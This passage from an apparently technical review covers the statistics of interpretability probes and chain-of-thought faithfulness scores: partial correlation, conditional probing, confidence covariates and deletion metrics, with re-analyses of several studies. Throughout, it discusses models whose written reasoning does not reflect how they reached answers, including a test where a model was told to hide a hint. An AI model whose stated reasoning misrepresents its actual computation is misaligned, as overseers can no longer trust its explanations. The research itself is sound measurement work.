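With 1,000 statements the standard error is about 0.03, so this result is compatible with zero. Now suppose the score correlates only 0.50 with the logit difference, and leave the other two figures alone:

(0.50 − 0.30) / √(0.75 × 0.64) ≈ 0.20 / 0.69 ≈ 0.29

The score's raw correlation with truth is 0.50 in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring the output too. The logit difference alone accounts for 36 percent of the variance in truth (0.60 squared). Adding the score raises that to 36.1 percent in the first case and 41.3 percent in the second, and even the larger gain is modest.

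### Conditional probing

Partial correlation in this form compares single numbers, but a probe reads a whole vector and often predicts a category. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) presents a version for probes.

Researchers had commonly trained one probe on the representation and another on a baseline, then subtracted the baseline probe's accuracy from the representation probe's. This goes wrong when the two contain different information about the answer. Suppose a representation encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe on this representation would do worse than a probe on the word alone. The difference would be negative even though the representation contains the information that the baseline lacks.

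Conditional probing compares two probes. The first receives the baseline and the representation, and the second receives the baseline with zeros in place of the representation. The difference in their performance measures what the representation adds to the baseline. This measure does not penalize the representation for lacking information that the baseline already provides.

Hewitt and colleagues ground this in a theory of usable information called V-information. The standard measure, Shannon's mutual information, counts anything that some computation could extract, however long it took. By that measure an encrypted document has as much information about its topic as the readable version. It is particularly unhelpful for activations, because a model computes them from the text: once someone has the text, the activations add zero mutual information about anything. V-information counts only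 what a chosen family of predictors, V, can extract. The uncertainty left about a property Y after seeing R is

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log f(Y given R) over all predictors f in V

and the information that a representation φ adds to a baseline B is

I_V(φ → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ)

Partial correlation is a special case. If V contains straight-line predictions with normally distributed errors, and both B and φ are single numbers, the added information is −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits, where r is the partial correlation. The belief score's 0.29 comes to about 0.06 bits and its 0.04 to about 0.001. (Truth is a yes-or-no outcome, so in practice the researcher would use logistic regression and get slightly different figures.)

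The method can raise an estimate as well as lower it. Hewitt and colleagues used the bottom-layer word vectors of two older language models, ELMo and RoBERTa, as baselines. Plain subtraction gave ELMo's first layer 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the baseline and its second layer 0.16, which suggested that the information was fading. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Most of the apparent loss arose because the second layer no longer stored information that the word already provided. RoBERTa also kept part-of-speech information beyond what the word provided into much deeper layers than subtraction had indicated, though the control made no difference for named entities and sentiment.

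They did not use the model's output as a baseline, but the method allows it. The researcher with the belief score could give one probe the logit difference alone and the other both the logit difference and the activation, then compare their predictions. A separate section covers baselines more generally.

### Predicting a model's errors beyond its confidence

Carmichael, whose average of 60.3 percent appeared earlier, used partial correlation to test whether mid-layer activations indicate when a model is about to predict badly. The outcome variable is per-token loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, so loss is high when that probability was low. The procedure has four steps and uses WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

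1. Fit a regression that predicts each token's loss from two covariates, the highest probability in the output and the length of the activation vector (its norm).
2. Label each token 1 if its loss was higher than the regression predicted, and 0 otherwise.
3. Train a linear probe on mid-layer activations to predict the label.
4. On held-out text, compute the partial correlation between the probe's score and the loss, controlling for the same two covariates.

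The last step uses ranks in place of raw values (Spearman correlation), so stretching or squeezing the scale of any one variable makes no difference. Carmichael also tried other sets of covariates on three models:

| Control | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Highest probability | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Highest probability and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
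| Highest probability, norm and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |
| Small neural network fed highest probability and norm | 0.319 | 0.259 | 0.120 |

Almost all of the drop comes from the highest probability, and the norm contributes next to nothing. GPT-2, the model that Carmichael tested most thoroughly, happens to be the one where the control removed least, 43.8 percent of the raw correlation. At the other end of the 14 models, Llama 3.1 8B lost 75.8 percent. (These are falls in the coefficient, not shares of variance.)

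The average fall of 60.3 percent is for the two standard covariates. With entropy included, the fall is 59 percent on GPT-2, 80 percent on Pythia 410M and 84 percent on Qwen. Carmichael sets the detection floor at a partial correlation of 0.15. Qwen 2.5 7B counts as healthy under the standard control, but with entropy included it would be below the floor, at 0.103. This comparison is rough because the floor was meant for the standard control, but it shows that the result depends heavily on which summary of the output goes into the regression.

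Entropy should be included from the start because loss is itself computed from the output, as −log q(token), where q is the model's probability distribution. If tokens turned up exactly as often as q implies, the average loss in a given context would equal the output's entropy, and no internal measure could predict it better. If the true frequencies are instead p, the average loss is the entropy of p plus the divergence of p from q. So anything an activation predicts about average loss beyond the output's entropy has to concern places where the model's probabilities are wrong. That would be useful to know, and it makes 0.211 a fairer figure for GPT-2 than 0.289. The highest probability is only a proxy for entropy, because when the top token has probability 0.5, the rest could belong to one other token or be spread over thousands.

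### A stricter control from the final layer

Entropy is only one of many ways to summarize the output. For a stricter test, Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict loss from the final-layer activations and added its prediction to the two standard covariates. The final-layer vector determines every logit, so in principle this network has access to the whole output.

Under the stricter control, GPT-2 had a partial correlation of 0.140 at layer 8, about half of the 0.288 found there under the standard control. Almost no correlation remained in Llama 3.2 3B (0.031) or Llama 3.1 8B (−0.002), but Llama 3.2 1B had 0.120. Mistral 7B had 0.156, although it has the same number of layers and attention heads as Llama 3.1 8B, and vectors of the same width.

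The Pythia models make a cleaner comparison because they share a training recipe. Three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had stricter residuals of 0.043, 0.003 and −0.012, while the six other configurations had between 0.088 and 0.169. No other Pythia size has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't separate depth from head count. One of the three, Pythia 1.4B, had a residual of 0.113 at step 1,000 and 0.003 at the end of training, even though its predictions improved greatly between the two. A discount measured on one model therefore can't be applied to another, or even to a later version of the same model.

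A positive residual here does not quite prove that the middle layers hold something the output lacks. The network reduces a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers to one prediction, and the mid-layer probe can still use whatever the network fails to learn about the output. Carmichael varied the network's hidden layer from 64 to 512 units on Qwen 2.5 7B and got a stable result, so the residual is unlikely to come from a lack of capacity. More training data or a better way of reading the output could still reduce it, and the study did not test stronger output-side monitors.

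### Checks on the study's own circularity

Carmichael uses confidence to build the probe's labels and then evaluates the probe with the same covariates. This circularity might produce a residual by itself, and six checks address that possibility.

One control used a separate set of documents for the regression behind the labels. The partial correlation changed by at most 0.017 across four models, so the overlap in data was not responsible for it. Another control replaced the probe with four simple statistics of GPT-2's activations, such as the sum of their squares. Their partial correlations were between −0.110 and −0.002, compared with 0.282 for a trained probe at the same layer. Evidently, not every function of the activations scores well under this procedure. The low score of 0.091 on Llama 3.2 3B, with labels built in the same way, supports the same conclusion.

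When Carmichael trained the probe on ordinary web text instead of Wikipedia, it failed on Qwen 2.5 7B, with a partial correlation of −0.029. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the labels do not create a signal, because the Wikipedia-trained probe scored 0.191 on the same web text, so the signal was present and training on web text failed to find it. Similar failures occurred on four of the six other models tested, which may reflect the fragility of the training more than the labels.

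The remaining two checks measure what a probe scores when it has learned nothing. Probes with random weights, attached to the intact language models, scored between −0.055 and 0.023 across 14 models, though one reached 0.078 on the smallest Pythia model. On GPT-2, probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.014 over ten shuffles, compared with 0.292 for the probe trained on real labels. On Pythia 1.4B, the shuffled average was −0.002 and the real score was 0.106, so even that small residual is not an artifact of probe training.

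Those two results don't show whether the probe only re-measures the model's output. A probe trained to predict the model's confidence would lose its correlation with loss just as completely if someone shuffled its labels or randomised its weights. Only controlling for the covariates can rule out re-measurement, and only to the extent that they capture the output.

The residual also has little practical value. Carmichael let the probe and output confidence each flag 10 percent of tokens on GPT-2, and counted any token with above-median loss as an error. Of all errors, 10.8 percent were caught by the probe and missed by confidence. If a monitor that flagged tokens at random had replaced the probe, that share would have been 8.1 percent. With 20 percent flagged, the shares were 14.9 percent for the probe and 13.0 percent for random flagging.

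On question-answering tasks, at the 20 percent rate, the probe alone caught between 10.9 and 13.4 percent of errors in seven of nine combinations of model and task. The study's claim that the probe catches about one in eight of the errors confidence misses is based on these figures. Carmichael computed no random baseline for those tasks, and the 13.0 percent from the GPT-2 test suggests that chance could account for much of the result. On confident falsehoods from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the probe's AUROC was 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556 on three models, so it is not much use for telling whether a fluent, confident answer is false.

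### Grammar and the probability of a sentence

Far more can remain after a control when the property does not closely track the output. In "The key to the cabinets are on the table", the verb is wrong, but people make this mistake often enough that a model should assign the sentence a fairly high probability. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, tested whether models represent grammaticality separately from probability. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged versions. They then applied the probe to sentences that linguists had constructed and labelled.

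The output measure here is string probability, the average log probability the model assigns to the sentence's tokens. On BLiMP, a large set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with about 0.60 for string probability. The two scores correlated at only 0.27. Across six models and three English test sets, the correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.47.

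Wang and colleagues do not report a partial correlation, but their figures allow a rough one. If both scores are normally distributed with equal spread in the two classes, the AUROCs correspond to correlations with grammaticality of about 0.45 and 0.18. The formula then gives

(0.45 − 0.27 × 0.18) / √((1 − 0.27²)(1 − 0.18²)) ≈ 0.42

so controlling for string probability barely lowers the probe's correlation with grammaticality. On GPT-2, controlling for confidence took away nearly half.

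They ran a regression in the other direction, adding string probability to the probe as an extra input, and found no consistent improvement. This shows that the output adds little to the activations, whereas a test for circularity needs to show that the activations add something to the output. A probe that had only recovered string probability from the activations would also gain nothing from receiving it again. Such recovery is possible, since a regression from hidden states to string probability reached an R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.51 and 0.73.

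The probe did worse than string probability at separating pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where both sentences are grammatical and only one is plausible. This is better evidence that the probe measures something other than string probability, since otherwise the two should have done about equally well. Another summary of the output might still explain some of the probe's success. A random word inserted into a sentence makes one token very surprising, and averaging over the sentence dilutes that effect, so a probe that tracked the most surprising token would beat the average without using any information about grammar.

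### Output length as a covariate

Features of the output other than confidence can also leak into a score. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) built a score for whether a model reasons in steps without being told to. They gave each question to two versions of Qwen3-4B under three prompts, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, asked for only the answer, or gave neither instruction. From each reply they took six measurements, including the average entropy, the time per token and how often the answer stayed the same when the question was reworded. The score is positive when the reply to the neutral prompt is closer to the step-by-step reply than to the answer-only reply.

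Only one of the six measures uses the model's internals. It is the drop in accuracy when the researchers zero the activations at apparently important steps. This drop was non-zero in only about 2 to 6 percent of cases, so the score mostly measures behaviour, despite its subject.

The first version of the metric gave high scores even to questions that need no chain of reasoning. The model trained to reason scored 1.90 on factual questions such as "How many states are in the US?", compared with 2.37 on grade-school maths problems. Singh and colleagues then regressed each measurement on the logarithm of the reply's length and kept the residuals. The factual score fell to 0.13, but the maths score fell only to 1.87. Of eight combinations of model, software and trivial task, five had significantly positive scores before the adjustment and one did afterwards. That one was no longer significant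 after a correction for the number of tests.

Before the adjustment, length was the main thing the six measurements shared. Switching from a distance measure that treats features as independent to one that allows for correlated features changed some scores by more than 0.5. After the adjustment, the same switch changed scores by at most 0.16.

### Why a copy can survive the control

All of these results depend on the covariate being a good measure of the output, and the formula shows how badly an imperfect one can mislead. Suppose the belief score is nothing but a noisy copy of the model's confidence and correlates 0.9 with it. The researcher's covariate also correlates 0.9 with true confidence, with independent errors, and true confidence correlates 0.6 with the outcome. The score and the covariate then correlate 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other, and each correlates 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 with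 the outcome. The partial correlation is

(0.54 − 0.81 × 0.54) / √((1 − 0.81²)(1 − 0.54²)) ≈ 0.103 / 0.494 ≈ 0.21

A perfect covariate would have left zero. On 1,000 statements, the remaining 0.21 is more than six standard errors from zero, so the researcher would report a highly significant effect for a score with no information of its own. Collecting more statements would increase the significance without reducing the 0.21. If the covariate correlated 0.99 with true confidence, only about 0.03 would remain.

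Even when the researcher can read the logits exactly, a single logit difference is a noisy measure of confidence if confidence means what holds across wordings. The logit difference comes from one wording of one question, and a model may be surer of the same statement under another wording. Averaging over several phrasings would give a better covariate. The leftover from this noise is as large as the residual on GPT-2 after the entropy control, so a residual of that size cannot by itself establish that a probe has found something new.

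Curved relationships cause a similar failure. Suppose the researcher wants to predict whether the model's answer is correct, and the score is the absolute value of the logit difference. If the logit difference is −2, 0 or 2 equally often, the score is 2, 0 or 2. The score is an exact function of the output, yet its correlation with the logit difference is zero because the two halves cancel, so a linear control for the logit difference removes nothing. Using ranks does not help, since they only straighten relationships that always go up or always go down. The researcher needs to control for the absolute value or use a flexible model that can learn the curve. Conditional probing with a linear family also misses this dependence.

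Carmichael checked for this with the small neural network in the last row of the table. On GPT-2, the network left a slightly larger partial correlation than the linear control did (0.319 against 0.289), which can happen because partial correlation is relative to the variation that remains in the outcome. On Llama 3.2 3B, it reduced the partial correlation from 0.091 to −0.005, so a nonlinear function of the covariates could account for the small correlation left by the linear control.

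On the yes-or-no questions in the hidden-reasoning study, the answer-only replies were 5 or 6 tokens long, while about 95 percent of the other replies ran to more than 100. With no replies of similar length to compare, the regression's adjustment for length relies on the relationship being a straight line across that gap.

A study can also control carefully for variables other than the output. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) examined steering vectors, directions added to activations to change a model's behaviour. They found that steering works better when the examples used to build the vector form well-separated groups, with a correlation of 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. They measured the effect of steering as the rate at which a logit difference changes as steering gets stronger. Neither control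 includes the model's output before steering, so the correlation cannot show that separation predicts anything beyond what the unsteered logits would. This doesn't undermine their goal of predicting when steering will succeed.

Even a residual that owes nothing to noise or curvature may not mean what the researcher hopes. Imagine that the belief score actually measures a habit of saying "true" whatever the statement. It has no correlation with truth, but it correlates 0.50 with the logit difference, which in turn correlates 0.60 with truth. The formula gives

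(0 − 0.50 × 0.60) / √(0.75 × 0.64) ≈ −0.43

After controlling for output confidence, the score appears to have a strong negative relationship with truth, because knowing the model's bias lets someone correct its answer. Adding the score raises the share of variance explained from 36 to 48 percent, which is real incremental value but not evidence that the score measures belief.

### Why a real effect can vanish

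The opposite error occurs when the internal state affects the outcome through the output. Suppose the belief score measures a real internal state perfectly. The state affects the logit difference (correlation 0.80), which affects whether a reader accepts the statement (0.60). If the state affects acceptance only in this way, it correlates 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 with acceptance, and the partial correlation controlling for the logit difference is exactly zero, even though changing the state would change what the reader does. A score that only copied the logit difference with some noise could give the same three correlations, and therefore the same zero, so no analysis of these correlations can distinguish the two cases.

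The control does less damage when the outcome is truth, because the output comes after the internal state rather than between it and the truth. If the facts shape the state and the state shapes the output, a perfect measure of the state would correlate 0.75 with truth, given the same correlations of 0.80 and 0.60. Controlling for the logit difference would lower this to 0.56, even though the relationship is genuine.

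If a score predicts nothing more once output confidence is controlled for, it isn't worth computing for someone who already has the output. But that result doesn't rule out the state the score is meant to measure, or its influence on behaviour. Per-token loss is an especially awkward outcome for testing either, because activations can affect it only through the output.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that if hidden reasoning makes replies longer, their adjustment for length also removes part of the reasoning they want to detect. They conclude that separating the effect of length from that of hidden reasoning would require changing the length of the replies directly and observing the effect on the score.

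## Comparisons across models: faithfulness scores that follow accuracy

The regression controls in the previous section compare tokens or statements within one model. Researchers also compare whole models, for example to test whether larger ones produce less trustworthy reasoning. In these comparisons, a score can also re-measure the output by ranking the models by their accuracy or confidence.

Most of these comparisons are about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation behind an answer. The explanation may be reasoning the model writes out, or an attribution, which scores each input word by importance. A convincing explanation can be unfaithful. For example, a model might recall an answer from its training data and write a derivation that played no part in producing the answer.

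Checking faithfulness directly would require knowing the model's computation, which researchers can't yet determine for a large model. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call this a key limitation of their work. Like most of the field, they instead altered the explanation and checked whether the answer changed.

### The share of unchanged answers

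Lanham and colleagues, almost all of them at Anthropic, used eight multiple-choice tests. They cut a 175-billion-parameter model's written reasoning short, or inserted a mistake into it, and asked for the answer. If the answer stayed the same, they took the reasoning to be post-hoc, meaning that the conclusion was already inevitable before the model wrote it. To compare models of different sizes, they used a cheaper version that removes the reasoning altogether:

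score = share of questions with the same answer with and without written reasoning

A high score counts as low faithfulness. They applied the metric to models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model had the lowest score on six of the eight tests and scored lower than the largest model on seven. They concluded that only models of a certain capability, and no higher, seem to produce faithful reasoning on a given task. If so, anyone who needs trustworthy reasoning may have to accept a less accurate model.

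In Lanham and colleagues' results for the 175-billion-parameter model, answers tended to depend less on the full reasoning in tests where the model was more accurate without reasoning. The rank correlation between the two measures across the eight tests is −0.92. Accuracy without reasoning ranged from 28 percent on algebra problems to 96 percent on easy science questions. Lanham and colleagues explained this kind of pattern by saying that a model relies less on written reasoning when it can already predict the answer confidently.

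### The re-analysis

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the size comparison on 15 openly available models from three families: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 with the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion) and Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion). In the Pythia family, the score fell and then rose with size, as it had in Anthropic's study, but the turning point was at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion.

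The smallest models scored high because they favoured one answer letter. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the 70-million-parameter Pythia model got 22.8 percent right, about what guessing would achieve, and none of its answers changed when it wrote out reasoning. On TruthfulQA, where the correct option in the original file is always A, the same model got 100 percent right without reasoning.

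To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options, asked each question again without reasoning, and divided the score by how often the model picked the same letter as before. Accuracy explained almost none of the variation in the original score (R² = 0.025) but most of the variation in the corrected one (R² = 0.74). They advise against using the rate of changed answers to assess faithfulness.

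### How accuracy alone raises the score

Suppose a model answers four-option questions twice, once directly and once after reasoning, and the two attempts have nothing to do with each other. Each is right with probability a, and wrong answers fall evenly on the other three options. The attempts agree when both are right or when both pick the same wrong option:

expected agreement = a² + (1 − a)²/3

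This is 25 percent for a model that guesses, 41 percent at an accuracy of 0.6 and 81 percent at 0.9. At 0.9, the score would still be 81 percent even if the second answer depended entirely on the written reasoning and the reasoning perfectly recorded how the model reached that answer. A model that is right 90 percent of the time on each attempt can't score below 80 percent, because it must get at least 80 percent of the questions right on both.

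Dividing the score by the same-letter rate to correct for letter bias strengthens the link with accuracy. A model that always picks A has a score and a same-letter rate of 100 percent, so its ratio is 1. For a model that guesses evenly, both figures are 25 percent and the ratio is again 1. An accurate model has a same-letter rate close to 25 percent, because shuffling leaves the correct option in place about a quarter of the time, so at an accuracy of 0.9 the ratio is about 3.3. This arithmetic accounts for some of the R² of 0.74.

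But the result doesn't depend on the division. In an alternative analysis, Bentham and colleagues ordered the options differently with and without reasoning, so that a model could not repeat an answer by repeating a letter. The undivided score was then even more strongly related to accuracy (R² = 0.862). The table gives their percentages for four models on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions. The "expected" columns are calculated with the formula above from each model's accuracies with and without reasoning.

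| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Unchanged, same order | Expected | Unchanged, different order | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 24.0 | 99.6 | 25.0 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 58.4 | 66.6 | 39.5 | 52.1 | 36.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.0 | 70.9 | 46.5 | 62.5 | 46.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 76.6 | 76.4 | 60.6 | 75.2 | 61.2 |

Changing the order of the options took the Pythia model from almost completely "unfaithful" to slightly below chance. Among the Llama models, the score in the different-order condition rises by 23 points from the smallest to the largest, and the expected agreement rises by 24, so accuracy could account for the whole trend.

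It might not, because agreement has less room to exceed the expected level when accuracy is high. As a share of that room, the excess agreement rises with model size when the order differs (from 24 to 36 percent) and falls slightly when the order stays the same (from 45 to 40 percent). The formula also treats all questions as equally hard. Real questions vary in difficulty, so two unrelated attempts would tend to succeed on the same easy ones and agree more often than the formula predicts.

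### Whether the correlation makes the score invalid

Lanham and colleagues' explanation is that more capable models settle more answers before they start writing. If that is true, a valid measure of post-hoc reasoning should rise with accuracy, so a correlation with accuracy would not be enough to discredit the score. The arithmetic is stronger evidence against the score, because it shows that the score would rise with accuracy even if more capable models didn't settle more answers in advance.

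The score is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because an unchanged answer shows at most that the model could have managed without the reasoning. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can still work it out by addition and describe the working accurately. Lanham and colleagues themselves say that post-hoc reasoning may be faithful. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may store the content of the reasoning steps in their weights and use it even when they write nothing down. They propose locating and editing that content. If the written steps are faithful, this should affect the answer more than editing random weights does.

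Comparing models with equal accuracy would help separate the two explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for another behavioural score. The researchers gave 15 leading models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one river is south of another and then the opposite, and sampled ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the difference matched its general bias towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar accuracy, but 1.84 percent of pairs (about 89) were unfaithful for the first and 0.45 percent (about 22) for the second.

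This shows that the rate doesn't simply measure accuracy, but accuracy still limits it. An unfaithful pair needs at least 5 incorrect responses out of 20, so a model that is right 99 percent of the time can have at most 4 percent unfaithful pairs. Greater accuracy therefore tends to make a model look more faithful by this measure, but less faithful by Lanham's. Arcuschin and colleagues say they measure behavioural faithfulness, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the internal computation.

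### Self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that all tests that edit the text and watch the answer measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Self-consistency means that a model's outputs agree with one another, which can happen even if separate parts of the network produced the answer and its explanation. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness, but even that is doubtful, because a model could contradict itself across two questions and describe its reasoning accurately both times.

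They ran the existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, between 1 and 65 percent of LLaMA 2 7B's explanations counted as faithful, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 100 percent on a test that inserts a suggested answer into the question and 0 percent on one that cuts the reasoning short. It got both scores because it hardly ever changes its answer, which counts as resisting the suggestion in the first test and as ignoring the reasoning in the second.

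Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. Scores range from −1 to 1. On the same task, GPT-2 scored 0.05 when the explanation came after the answer and 0.00 when it came before. They find the contributions by hiding words and recording how the output probabilities change, so CC-SHAP also works from outputs. They present it as a finer measure of self-consistency and say that measuring faithfulness remains an unsolved problem. They found no trend with model size between 7 and 40 billion parameters, though they could not rule one out.

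### Deletion scores for attributions

Researchers usually test attributions by deletion. They remove the input words in order of claimed importance, starting with the highest, and average the drop in the model's output over all the steps:

deletion score = (1/N) × Σ [output on the full input − output with the top i words removed]

The sum runs from i = 1 to N, the number of words. A high score is supposed to mean that the attribution found the words that matter. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the score also depends on how the model's output responds to deletion. They use two models simple enough for the correct attribution to be known:

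model 1 = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

model 2 = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

With every input set to 1, both models output 1, and the weights are the correct attributions. Deleting inputs in the correct order, largest weight first, lowers model 1's output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average drop of 0.75. For model 2, the cumulative drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but model 2 scores better because it relies mostly on one input.

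Their solution is to find the lowest and highest scores that any deletion order could give for that model and input, and rescale:

normalized score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The lowest possible scores are 0.50 for model 1 and 0.35 for model 2, so both normalized scores equal 1. For long inputs, checking every order would take too many runs, so Edin and colleagues search for approximate limits.

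The limits differ widely across real language models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalization changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of attribution methods within a model. On a set of news articles, the rank correlation between the original and normalized deletion scores was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Edin and colleagues found eleven earlier studies that compared models using the original scores.

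Large differences can remain after normalization. The best attribution method scored 0.75 on one model and 0.44 on another, which may mean that the second model violates the attribution methods' assumptions about how models combine words. The normalized score is still computed entirely from outputs, but it no longer penalises an attribution for the range of outputs its model allows.

Comparing belief scores across models would need similar care, because the belief direction is likely to separate "true" from "false" answers more cleanly in a model that is surer of them. Suppose the score disagrees with the answer on 5 percent of statements in one model and 12 percent in another. The second model may only be less confident in its answers, rather than hiding its beliefs more often.

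### Entropy in a 2026 faithfulness score

A score from November 2026 uses the whole output distribution instead of checking only whether the answer changed. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) have a separate language model mark which earlier steps each step of the reasoning needs, and which steps the final answer needs. They then run the original model with different parts of its reasoning removed:

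answer unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

D₁ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (which is zero when two distributions are identical) between the model's predictions for the answer given all the steps and its predictions given only the needed steps. D₂ is the same kind of divergence between its predictions given only the needed steps and its predictions given only the question. The score is high if the answer depends heavily on steps that shouldn't matter. A global version adds these divergences over the whole response, and an inefficiency score gives the share of the total that comes from steps that don't lead to the answer.

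Across ten combinations of four models and several datasets, the rank correlation between answer unfaithfulness and answer entropy ranged from 0.330 to 0.796. For D₁ alone, it ranged from 0.483 to 0.883. The global score correlated much more weakly with answer entropy, from 0.044 to 0.236, and inefficiency had almost no correlation with it.

D₁ should overlap somewhat with entropy because it is computed from the same distribution. When the last step states the answer, the model copies it with near certainty whether or not the other steps are present, so both quantities are close to zero. In one example, where the last step gives the area of a circle as 25π, answer unfaithfulness was about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

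The formula doesn't force D₁ and entropy to rise together, though. A model could be certain with all the steps and uncertain with only the needed ones, which would give a high D₁ and a low entropy. At steps further from the answer, Liu and colleagues often found negative correlations using the same formula, as low as −0.54. The link with entropy may therefore be partly real, with uncertain models using more of their earlier text. A partial correlation would show how much of the score remains after controlling for entropy.

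Neither unfaithfulness nor inefficiency consistently predicted wrong answers. AUROCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.63 for answer unfaithfulness, 0.38 to 0.61 for global unfaithfulness, and 0.49 to 0.60 for inefficiency. So this unfaithfulness score does not re-measure accuracy, though it may well be measuring confidence.

There is also some evidence that answer unfaithfulness detects what it is meant to. Liu and colleagues privately told a model that an expert agreed with its answer and instructed it not to mention this. Answer unfaithfulness on competition maths problems rose from 3.1 to 5.0 percent, while the global score did not rise. In the circle example, answer unfaithfulness rose to 12.5 percent although the visible derivation was essentially the same. A hint could also change how certain the model is, so holding entropy constant would make the test stronger.

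Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. On questions that require combining several facts, answer unfaithfulness was 13.9 percent for Ministral 3 8B and 5.5 percent for Qwen3 30B. Ministral's score may be higher because it relies more on irrelevant steps, or just because its answers are less certain. The score also depends on the format. When Liu and colleagues stopped requiring numbered steps, Qwen's score on the maths problems rose from about 3 percent to 9.2 percent.

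### What a handful of models can establish

The smallest Pythia model is enough to show that an unchanged answer need not reflect any reasoning, post-hoc or otherwise. Faithfulness scores can also vary for reasons other than accuracy, as two Claude models with similar accuracy show.

Establishing a trend takes many more models. With four models, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and with 15 it has to exceed 0.51. These thresholds assume the models are independent, but models in one family share most of their training data and methods. Bentham and colleagues' plots contain 120 points, one for each model on each test, but these come from only 15 models in three families. Their tables also list identical results on ARC-Easy, to two decimal places, for three FLAN-T5 models of very different sizes. This is probably a mistake, and if so, one result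 is counted three times.

The shape of a trend is even harder to establish. On addition problems, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had the lowest score of the three sizes. This is consistent with Lanham's finding but is weak evidence for it, because the middle model would come lowest a third of the time if the order were random.

The main problem is that larger models tend to be more accurate, more confident and differently trained all at once. Even with more models, we couldn't use a correlation across them to determine which of these differences a score follows. Successive checkpoints from one training run would hold the data and architecture fixed, but accuracy and confidence would still change together.

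Studying many responses from one model avoids differences between models, but it doesn't show whether the same relationship holds across models. Liu and colleagues' correlations rest on hundreds or thousands of responses per model, so they are precise for those four models, but they don't show that a model with higher average entropy would also have higher average unfaithfulness. For the same reason, their weak results for correctness don't contradict Bentham and colleagues' R² of 0.74, which comes from a comparison across models and tests and uses a different score.

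## Baselines: does the internal measure beat the output or the text alone?

Within a single model, researchers can test an internal measure directly by comparing it with a baseline predictor that uses only the output or only the text.

### How to measure incremental value

Suppose the researcher with the belief score wants to predict which of the 1,000 test statements are true. The test follows the logic of conditional probing and has five steps.

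1. Fit a baseline that predicts truth from the output (the logit difference and the entropy, say) or from the wording of the statement.
2. Fit a second predictor to the activations, or use the belief score as it stands.
3. Fit a third predictor to both sets of inputs.
4. Score all three on statements that played no part in the fitting.
5. Subtract the baseline's score from the combined predictor's score.

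If the baseline has an AUROC of 0.80, the belief score 0.82 and the combination 0.83, the incremental value is 0.03, the combination's lead over the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues warned about simply subtracting the baseline's score from the belief score's, which here gives 0.02, because a weak predictor can still add something to a strong one. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps. The failure rate of a model's other attempts at the same task predicted, with an AUROC of 0.894, whether a run would fail. Features of the current run reached only 0.726, but the two together reached 0.923.

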